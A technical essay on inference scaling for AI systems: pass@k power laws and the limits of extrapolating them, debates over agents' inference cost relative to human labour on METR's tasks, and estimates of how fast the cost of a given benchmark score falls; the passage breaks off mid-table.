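Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the small model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of problems on a single attempt and 57% within 10,000. For most models and benchmarks, the logarithm of the share solved followed a power law in the number of attempts, though a few curves fitted badly. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But methods that had to choose an answer without knowing the solution improved by less than one percentage point.

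Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is surprising here. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power of k. With p = 0.5, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. When they plotted 128 MATH problems separately, each followed an exponential, but the average over the same problems followed a power law.

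The explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that for small p, the density of tasks with success probability p is Cp^(b−1), where C and b are constants. When b is 1, very hard tasks are as common as slightly less hard ones, and when b is below 1, tasks pile up near zero. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1−p)^k × Cp^(b−1) over all values of p. When k is large, only tasks with tiny p still contribute, and for them (1−p)^k is very close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp moves every k outside the integral:

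average failure ≈ C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b, so the average failure rate falls as k^(−b), although no single task's failure rate does.

A rougher argument leads to the same result. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it. The remaining failures are roughly the tasks with p under 1/k, whose share is proportional to (1/k)^b. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, four times as many if b is 0.5, and 16 times as many if b is 0.25.

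Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average can arise only from a distribution of this form. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that if very hard tasks become rare fast enough as p approaches zero, average failure falls faster than any power of k. If the model has no chance at all on some tasks, average failure levels off at the share of such tasks. Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in one of Brown and colleagues' benchmarks in 10,000 attempts each, but that result can't distinguish a zero chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

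### Predicting many attempts from few

A power law should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the obvious way to forecast is to measure a few attempts, draw the line and extend it. The MATH results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how this can go wrong. From the same data, Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculate failure rates of 33.1% after 16 attempts and 6.7% after 1,000. Together with Brown and colleagues' results for 100 and 10,000 attempts, that gives four points on one curve:

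| Attempts per problem | Problems still unsolved | Exponent b since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.1% | |
| 100 | 17.1% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.63 |

A forecaster who measured b between 16 and 100 attempts would predict that 3.3% of problems remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, about twice the real figure. The real figure is also uncertain, because it represents only two problems out of 128. At the far end of such a curve, the exponent depends on a few of the hardest tasks.

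The error can also go the other way. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes failure as a sum of two power laws, a large one that fades quickly and a small one that fades slowly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the failure rate after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.25. It drops from 55% at one attempt to 7.8% at ten, which gives an exponent of 0.85. Extrapolating with that exponent gives a failure rate of 0.02% at 10,000 attempts. The true rate is 0.5%, more than 20 times higher, because almost all of the remaining failure comes from the slow term, which contributed little at first.

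Kazdan and colleagues have further objections to fitting a line to the logarithms. The points along the curve come from the same attempts, so ten points are not ten independent measurements. The points also vary in precision, which ordinary regression does not account for. In their tests, the fitted lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

They instead estimate the distribution of difficulty and calculate the curve from it. They assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits how often the model solved each problem. They also spend more attempts on the problems with the fewest successes, because easy problems provide little information about the tail. On three datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, this method predicted the results better than earlier methods. Schaeffer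 and colleagues had found a similar advantage for a related method, which cut the relative error about tenfold in simulations where they knew the true exponent.

Both approaches need an assumption about tasks too hard to measure with the available data, and Singh and Singh prove that this assumption is unavoidable. With n attempts at each task, an evaluator can measure the failure rate for up to n attempts. Beyond n, very different curves can fit the same results exactly, however many tasks the benchmark contains. For example, a task that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts and one it solves once in 100,000 will both nearly always score zero out of 16. After 1,000 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of having solved the first and a 1% chance of having solved the second. Adding more tasks gives a more precise estimate of how many score zero, but doesn't help the evaluator tell these two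 kinds of task apart.

To see how much this matters, they tested how well 16 attempts per problem could predict the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the rate could be anywhere between 0.003% and 7.6%. The rate in the full data was 3.1%. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges assume enough problems to remove ordinary sampling error, and they would be wider for a real benchmark of 128 problems.

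The beta distribution can fail badly when one task is much harder than the rest. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than a fifth of the time. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, whereas the data suggested about 0.2%. Singh and Singh ask that anyone who publishes such a forecast include the full range of answers that the data allow.

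### What the exponent belongs to

In the derivation, the exponent b depends on how hard a given set of tasks is for a given model. Removing a benchmark's ten hardest tasks therefore changes b, even if the model stays the same.

Training also changes the exponent. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied a linear predictor, a learning system simple enough to solve exactly. In that system, the exponent is the smaller of two numbers. One rises as the system trains on more examples, and the other depends only on how common intrinsically hard cases are. So training steepens the curve until it reaches the limit set by the tasks, after which more training still lowers the failure rate but no longer changes the slope. A linear predictor is much simpler than an AI agent, though tests on image labels and a mathematics task showed a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues had already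 noticed that on a given benchmark, models from the same family produced curves of about the same steepness, shifted sideways, which hints at such a limit.

The exponent can even change with the order in which a model attempts the tasks. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare two policies for dividing a fixed number of attempts across a large pool of problems. Under the first, the model works on each problem until it succeeds, and eventually reaches one that uses up the rest of the budget. If b is below 1, which they describe as the common case, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, and the number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power b. Under the second, the model moves on after every failure and returns to the problem later, and the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. With b at 0.5, a hundred times the budget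 solves ten times as many problems under the first policy and a hundred times as many under the second. The proportional growth lasts only while the pool has untried problems, so it soon ends on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

Feedback has a similar effect on long attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, each tenfold increase in tokens added 8.2 points with feedback on whether answers were right and 4.4 points without it.

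Time horizons also complicate the estimate, because equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. An α measured over the first step would be higher than one measured over the second. AISI's horizons all lie above 30 minutes, so they may avoid this distortion, but they were measured on different tasks from those in Nguyen and Fithian's study.

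Mixing tasks of different difficulty also makes it hard to tell how the failure rate changes during a single long attempt. Ord once proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, and later concluded that the chance declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data cannot show this. If each task had a constant failure rate, but the rate varied between tasks, the average would appear to decline in the same way, because the tasks on which agents last longest are mostly the easier ones.

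Whatever its cause, the shape of this decline affects how the 80% horizon relates to the 50% horizon. The decline is often modeled with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter equals 1 when the failure rate is constant. Published estimates of this parameter for leading models run from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the 50% horizon is 3.5 times the 80% horizon, and at 0.6 it is 6.6 times. If the parameter were the same at both of AISI's budgets, α would be 0.60 at either success rate. If it rose from 0.6 at the small budget to 0.9 at the large one, α for the 50% horizon would be 0.39, and if it fell from 0.9 to 0.6, α would be 0.81. AISI's post does not show which case applies, so a forecaster who uses 0.60 in a model of 50% horizons is assuming that the parameter is the same at both budgets.

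### Rival curves through the same three points

Many benchmarks have no time horizon, and forecasters then have to extend the score itself. This raises the same difficulty in another form, because they must choose a type of curve before they can fit it. Suppose a model scores 20% at $1 per task, 30% at $10 and 40% at $100 on a benchmark of 100 tasks. All four of these invented curves are compatible with the results:

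| Curve | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 10 points per tenfold increase | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Logistic curve, levelling off at 100% | 20% | 29% | 40% | 53% | 64% |
| S-shaped curve with a 60% ceiling | 20% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 53% |
| Each tenfold increase closes a quarter of the gap to 60% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 43% | 47% |

The standard error of a 40% score on 100 tasks is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 points, while the largest error in the table is 2.5 points. At $10,000, the predictions range from 47% to 64%. The last two curves differ by 6 points although they have the same ceiling, so knowing the ceiling is not enough to predict how quickly scores approach it as spending rises.

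Theory offers some support for the straight line. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a search through learned skills and derives accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. AISI and Irregular measured roughly that pattern in cybersecurity. A constant α would also produce it if a benchmark's tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of the time they take humans. With 25 of 100 tasks in each tenfold range of human time, an α of 0.6 would add 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. But every curve in the table was measured only over the range that was affordable to test, where it is nearly straight.

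More data would distinguish the curves, but some comparisons would cost much more than others. At one cent per task, the straight line predicts a score of zero and the logistic curve predicts about 9%, so a hundred runs costing $1 in total would help tell them apart. Such cheap runs would provide little evidence about a ceiling, however, because the S-shaped curve that levels off at 60% predicts about 7% at that price, too close to the logistic curve's 9% to distinguish.

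Finding a ceiling takes expensive runs. At $1,000 per task, the straight line is 7 points above the lowest curve, and a test needs about 200 tasks, costing $200,000, for that gap to be twice the standard error. The S-shaped curve with the same ceiling is only 2 points below the line at $1,000, so an evaluator would have to spend $10,000 per task, where the gap is nearly 7 points. That test would also need about 200 tasks and would cost more than $2 million.

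Records of individual tasks can make it cheaper to judge whether scores are near a ceiling, because an average score leaves out most of the information from a run. A ceiling just above 40% is unlikely if most of the agents that failed at $100 were still making progress when the money ran out, and more plausible if most were repeating a rejected answer. Several attempts at each task would also show whether the model sometimes solves the hard ones or never does.

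Early results from a single run are a weak guide even to the rest of that run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the progress of AI research agents from the first 5% to 20% of a run. On 47 tasks, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better than assuming that the agent's best score so far would never improve. Scores in these runs rise in steps, with long flat stretches between gains, and the models kept predicting gains that never came. Given several runs of each task, they could rank the tasks by how much room for improvement remained, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rankings got better as the number of runs rose from two to eight. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but lists whether this can be done among its open questions.

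## Are longer tasks being won by spending more relative to human labour?

According to the most detailed public figures, longer tasks are mostly not being won by spending more relative to human labour. When leading models succeed at METR's software tasks near the limit of their ability, the inference costs about 3% of a person's pay for the same work. That share did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Toby Ord had earlier concluded the opposite from one of METR's charts. Much of the disagreement is about token prices and which cost is used to calculate the ratio.

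The answer affects every forecast that extends METR's trend, because the headline time horizons show what a model can do regardless of cost. If each new record costs more relative to human labour, agents will be able to complete tasks of a given length well before anyone would pay to use them for that work. If the relative cost is steady, the trend also describes work that companies can afford to have agents do.

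### Ord's hourly costs

Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that over seven years models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Multiplying these figures gives a 400-million-fold increase, while the task horizon grew only several thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Efficiency gains cancelled an unknown part of the increase.

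Ord proposed tracking an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the number of hours that task takes a person. An agent that spends $10 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $5 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and costs both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less cost-competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks.

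METR runs models until their performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so its total spending on each model includes varying amounts of waste. Instead of these totals, Ord used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots horizon against cost on logarithmic axes. METR had run each model once with a large budget, then calculated the horizon at each lower cost by counting every run still unfinished at that cost as a failure.

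On such a chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Human workers cost $120 an hour at best and roughly follow one of these lines, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first, then bend and flatten.

Ord marked two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", the curve touches its lowest line of constant hourly cost, so the agent is cheapest per hour there. The scaling exponent α equals 1 at this point. Ord also calls it the point where diminishing returns set in, but strictly, the gain from each extra dollar starts to shrink earlier, and by the sweet spot it has fallen to the average gain per dollar. At the "saturation point", α has dropped to 0.1, so a 10% larger budget adds only 1% to the horizon. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 0.1 is arbitrary.

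| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |

At these rates, GPT-5 needs a budget of about $10 to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours. The budget grows about 25-fold while the horizon grows 2.7-fold, so the average α is only 0.31. To reach its full horizon, o3 needs a budget of $525 per task, compared with $180 for a human, and it still fails half the time.

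Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points, though the correlation was weak. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall increasingly behind METR's trend. If agents first reach some task length at ten times human cost, and the cost of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, they will not match human cost until 12 to 17 months later.

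The chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves also jump at the right-hand end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment, so it may have been making progress where the curve looks flat. A more serious problem is that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord suspected that the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 were several times lower, which would shift their curves to the left. Those models had both long horizons and high hourly costs, so the correlation depends heavily on them.

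A later METR chart supports that suspicion, because the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest is smaller when the chart counts tokens instead of dollars. Longer horizons were still associated with higher token use. Ord also noticed that o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets, so a newer model can need a minimum amount of spending before it outperforms an older one.

### What individual tasks cost

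A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to compare each model's cost with the cost of human labour. It covered successful runs on tasks whose length was within roughly a quarter of the model's 50% horizon. For recent frontier models, the median ratio of model cost to human cost was about 3%, or $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour at $120. The ratio showed no upward trend from one frontier model to the next.

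In METR's data, the cost of successful runs relative to human labour falls as tasks get longer. It should rise if horizons had grown through a few very expensive successes on long tasks. The author does not conclude that agents are more efficient at long tasks, because models pass few of them and probably pass the ones that happen to need little work.

The reply also examines how fast horizons would have grown if companies had capped spending at a set fraction of human cost. It defines an affordable horizon as the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within that cap. This chance is the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer, multiplied by the probability that a successful run stays under the cap, which rises. For example, an agent might pass 70% of two-hour tasks that a person would charge $240 to do. A cap of 1/32 would allow $7.50 per task.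 If 80% of the agent's successes cost less than that, its chance of an affordable success is 56%, so its affordable horizon is longer than two hours.

For models released after 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the author capped spending at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost or set no cap. The tightest caps excluded some models, but enough others stayed below them to continue the trend. Even if the cap caused the whole difference in doubling time, it would change a forecast only modestly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.0 months grows 256-fold and one that doubles every 3.3 months grows about 155-fold, which leaves the slower one two to three months behind.

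### Dividing a maximum by a typical task

The reply argues that Ord's method greatly overstates hourly costs because the budget and the horizon describe different tasks. A model with a 1.6-hour horizon passes some four-hour tasks, and each of those successes raises its horizon because METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of every length. To reach its full horizon, the model therefore needs a budget that covers its most expensive successes on long tasks. Ord divides that budget by 1.6 hours, although a typical 1.6-hour task uses only a small part of it.

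Suppose some four-hour tasks cost $60 each and a typical 1.6-hour task costs $2. Ord's method gives $60 / 1.6, or $37.50 an hour. The typical task actually costs $1.25 an hour, so the method overstates its hourly cost by a factor of 30.

In METR's data, the author finds that hourly costs are overstated by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. This sevenfold variation between models is large enough to create or hide a trend. Ord's trend would have been unaffected if the costs had been overstated by the same factor for every model.

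The results for GPT-5 suggest that Ord's inputs were a larger problem than the method. In the reply's data, a maximum of roughly $10 per task is enough for a horizon of about two hours, so Ord's method would give about $5 an hour, whereas Ord read $120 an hour from METR's chart. The difference between those two figures must come from the inputs, chiefly the o1-based prices and METR's later revision of its tasks. The method accounts for the remaining five- or sixfold difference, since GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, or a little under $1 an hour. Across all the models in the reply, Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour with the newer data, which is always less than the human rate.

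A maximum budget is still useful because it shows how much a company must be willing to risk on one difficult task. But the total bill, which depends on the average cost of a run, is a better guide to whether agents are becoming expensive relative to people, because most runs stop well short of the maximum. METR notes in its July 2026 review of ways to measure agents that giving every task the same fixed budget will produce a different curve from dividing the same average budget according to difficulty.

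The reply thanks Ord for comments on a draft, which does not mean that Ord accepts its conclusions.

### How solid is the 3%?

The figure counts only successful runs. Including the cost of failed runs gives the cost per success, which METR's review calls cost-of-pass. At a 50% horizon, there is one failure per success on average. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the ratio doubles from 3% to 6%. If it costs five times as much, the ratio is 18%. Failed runs would have to cost about 32 times as much as successful ones for the inference cost to equal the human wage.

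In the reply's analysis, including failed runs raised the median ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, but barely changed it for most other models. Ratios were also well below 1 and showed no upward trend at the 80% horizon, where most runs succeed and models have less room to pass only the cheap tasks, though o1-preview and o1 were again more expensive.

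Cost-of-pass assumes that a model that fails a task may succeed on another try. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. For the tasks that GPT-5 always fails, a company pays for the inference and then pays a person to do the task.

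The GDPval benchmark, which covers economically valuable work from real occupations, uses a measure that includes this human labour. It adds the costs of the model's attempt, an expert's review, and having a person redo the work if the attempt is not good enough. For example, if a person charges $240 for a two-hour task, inference at a ratio of 3% costs $7.20, a 15-minute review costs $30, and a 50% chance of redoing the task adds $120. The total is about $157, or 66% of the human cost, and inference makes up less than 5% of it. Free inference would only reduce the total to $150, so at a ratio this low, greater reliability would save far more than cheaper tokens.

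The token costs behind the 3% are also approximate. METR's data give only each run's total tokens, so the author multiplied that total by the plain average of the model's input and output prices. This assumes the agent writes as much as it reads. If an agent reads eight times as much as it writes, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, a run that actually cost $1.30 is estimated at $2.70. The author also took prices from OpenRouter, which resells access to models and charged twice Anthropic's own price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both errors make agents look too expensive. The author did find the method reasonably accurate on a few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost.

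Differences in scaffolds could distort the trend. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks the scaffold that suits it, so better software around the newer models may partly explain why the cost ratio looks steady. The author could not find data with the scaffold held fixed, but argues that scaffold differences would have to change costs severalfold to noticeably affect the trend.

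The human side of the ratio is just as uncertain. METR believes its times are longer than an experienced employee would need, because the people it hires are new to each project. If an employee who knows the code needs a third of the time, the 3% becomes 9%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and would put the cost ratio between 1.3% and 7%.

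The trend estimates were more robust than the level estimates, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, making agents' cost ratios on those tasks appear too high.

None of these corrections brings the ratio close to 1 on tasks of a few hours. Assuming that it stays flat on much longer tasks is a larger risk. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The cost ratio could therefore fall over that range, because the cost of human labour would grow faster than the agent's, and rise again beyond it. A comparison of models whose horizons grew from minutes to hours would mix the fall with the rise and might show no trend.

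In AISI's rough illustration, a week-long task takes about 1,000 times the tokens of an hour-long one. It takes only 40 times the human time, so at constant token prices the ratio of AI cost to human cost would rise 25-fold, from 3% to 75%. AISI's fitted relationship, in which tokens grow no faster than human time, implies no rise.

### Larger tasks or more effort on the same task

To show which kind of growth has occurred, Redwood Research suggests plotting the agent's cost relative to human cost, instead of in dollars, on the horizontal axis of the cost chart. An agent that takes on tasks twice as long for twice the money then moves straight up, because the human cost of the work has also doubled. An agent that needs a larger share of human pay to do longer tasks moves up and to the right, and Redwood counts only the rightward movement as inference scaling.

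Redwood drew its charts with invented data and only suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly upward. It named one likely exception, the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more inference relative to human cost. The 3% ratio and its flat trend are the measurements Redwood's argument lacked, at least for METR's tasks.

If the ratio of inference cost to human cost stays constant, a forecaster can extend the horizon trend without correcting for affordability. At a ratio of 3%, a 40-hour task would cost $144 in inference, compared with $4,800 for a person at $120 an hour. If the ratio rises, the correction depends on how fast. A ratio of 3% that doubles every year reaches 100% in about five years, and one that triples every year gets there in a little over three. After that, companies would have to pay more than the human price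 for each further gain, or wait for inference to become cheaper.

A low ratio also means that developers have a reserve they have not used. If they were willing to spend as much as a person costs, the ratio could rise about 33-fold. The extra horizon this would buy depends on α. When the horizon H grows as the budget B to the power α, the cost ratio r is proportional to B/H, and therefore to B^(1−α). Solving for the horizon gives

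H ∝ r^(α/(1−α))

For tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood imagines that eight times the compute might double the horizon, which gives α = 1/3. Each doubling of the horizon then quadruples the cost ratio, so a 33-fold rise in the ratio makes the horizon almost six times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow that much in about nine months anyway. If α were 0.6, the value estimated from AISI's cybersecurity results, the formula would give a horizon about 190 times as long. That would require more than 6,000 times the budget per task, but AISI's measurements cover only a twentyfold increase.

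Whatever α is, developers can use up this reserve only once. The reply to Ord concludes that higher spending can only make capabilities arrive earlier than the existing trend predicts. This follows if a rising ratio has not contributed to the trend so far. A ratio of 1 is not a strict limit, because some buyers would pay more than the human price for work that is faster, more secret or too dangerous for people, and an employer may value a finished week-long project at more than 40 times an hour of work.

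### Comparing results bought at different prices

A single cost ratio can fully describe an agent only if the agent's curve has the same shape as the human curve. METR's review formalises this using s_A(x), the score an agent achieves with spending x, and s_H(x), the score a human achieves with the same spending. The inverse functions give the spending needed to reach a score s. METR's "human-relative cost" is the human spending divided by the agent's, s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s). This is the reciprocal of the cost ratio, so a cost ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a human-relative cost of 4.

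In an invented example, people's output is proportional to their pay, so output can be measured in dollars of human work. An agent given x dollars produces 20√x dollars' worth of human work.

| Value of the result in human pay | Agent's cost | Cost ratio | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25 | 0.25 | $75 |
| $200 | $100 | 0.5 | $100 |
| $400 | $400 | 1 | $0 |
| $800 | $1,600 | 2 | −$800 |

The same agent costs a quarter as much as a person or twice as much, depending on how ambitious the task is. METR expects most real curves to look broadly like this, with agents ahead at low spending and people ahead at high spending. A forecaster comparing last year's agent with this year's therefore has to use the same measure for both. Otherwise, a rising cost ratio might mean only that evaluators tested the newer agent further along its curve.

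METR offers two measures that account for the curve's shape. The expenditure horizon is the highest spending at which the agent still matches a person with the same budget, $400 in the example. The expenditure saving is the most an employer can save by using the agent. In the example it is $100, reached when the employer spends $100 on the agent. At that point another dollar buys the same progress from the agent as from a person, and beyond it the employer gets more by paying a person.

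METR warns that the expenditure horizon can be unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. If spending x gets a result of kx^α from the agent and x from people, the curves cross where x = k^(1/(1−α)). An agent that produces 10% more at every level of spending then has an expenditure horizon 1.21 times as high when α is 0.5, and 2.6 times as high when α is 0.9. If agents beat people at every level of spending, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value, but the cost ratio still works.

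METR adds that spending should include everything the work requires. An agent that improves a program by running experiments may spend more on the experiments than on its own tokens, and a ratio based on inference alone would leave out that cost.

### Horizons of a working week

Frontier models can now finish much longer tasks than those in the cost analyses. METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

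METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the earlier suite barely covered the best models, even after a January expansion raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With 31 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is still about 9 percentage points. METR (2026) reported in March that results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. At a fixed budget, a 20% shorter horizon raises Ord's hourly cost by 25%, so a correction that mainly affects recent models can change the apparent trend in cost.

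Most human times in the November suite are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true times, the cost ratios for those tasks will appear to be half their true values, and a real increase could go unnoticed.

The update also includes work that can't be checked automatically, where the results were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

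Everyday work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Faisal describes how the investor Ramez Naam analysed internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates of about 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

A company that relied on the longer figures would lose most of the expected saving, however cheap the inference. Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of a set of two-hour tasks, inference costs 3% as much as human labour, and each result takes 15 minutes to review. By the GDPval measure, the company would pay 3% of the human cost for inference, 12.5% for review and 80% for people to redo the failures, for a total of 95.5% of what it would have paid without the agent.

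## How fast does the cost of a given score fall?

The lowest cost of reaching a score that AI has already reached falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 each year, according to the two studies that measure it most directly. A third study, which covers list prices across the whole market, finds a fall of only about 40% a year after adjusting for quality. Projecting a cost curve forward in time means choosing among these rates. After two years, a $100 result would cost 59 cents at the fastest rate and $36 at the slowest.

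### Three ways to measure the fall

The simplest method is to pick a score and find the cheapest way of reaching it at each date. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, does this for five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That compounds to about a thirteenfold fall each year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

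Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. (They call it o3, but they give the release date of the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall by their unrounded figures. This is unusually fast, since a thirteenfold fall each year would give only about 47-fold over 18 months. The cost of a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games.

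Gundlach and colleagues fitted a trend through many models at once. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then kept only the models on the cost frontier at the time, and fitted this equation to them:

log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × date

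The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.9 at 95%. The logit stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Because the equation controls for the score, b₂ gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score.

By this method, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on the AIME mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, is 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes no fall.

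To find out how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2 and 3.3, which they attribute to algorithmic progress in a broad sense that includes better training data. Across all models, prices fell faster than for open-weight models alone, by a further factor of 1.16 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, which they attribute to shrinking profit margins.

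The algorithmic part is probably slightly larger than they say. They treat hardware costs as falling 30% a year, but the source they cite reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. A 23% fall would make the algorithmic factor about 3.5 or 3.6.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures AI prices the way a statistical agency would measure computer prices. An index that follows each existing model's list price fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Providers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and such an index misses that improvement. Suppose a basic model costs $1 per million tokens and a better one costs $2. If a new model as good as the better one launches at $1, the price of that quality has halved, although no existing price has changed.

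A hedonic index corrects for this by estimating how price depends on quality. Zhu combined scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, then regressed the logarithm of list price on capability and month. The month terms show how the price changes when capability stays the same. They fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, so each year's price for the same capability was e^(−0.51), or 60%, of the previous year's. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole fall comes from the models becoming more capable.

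The table puts these estimates in the same units.

| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall | As a percentage | In natural logs | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route to a score, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 92% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
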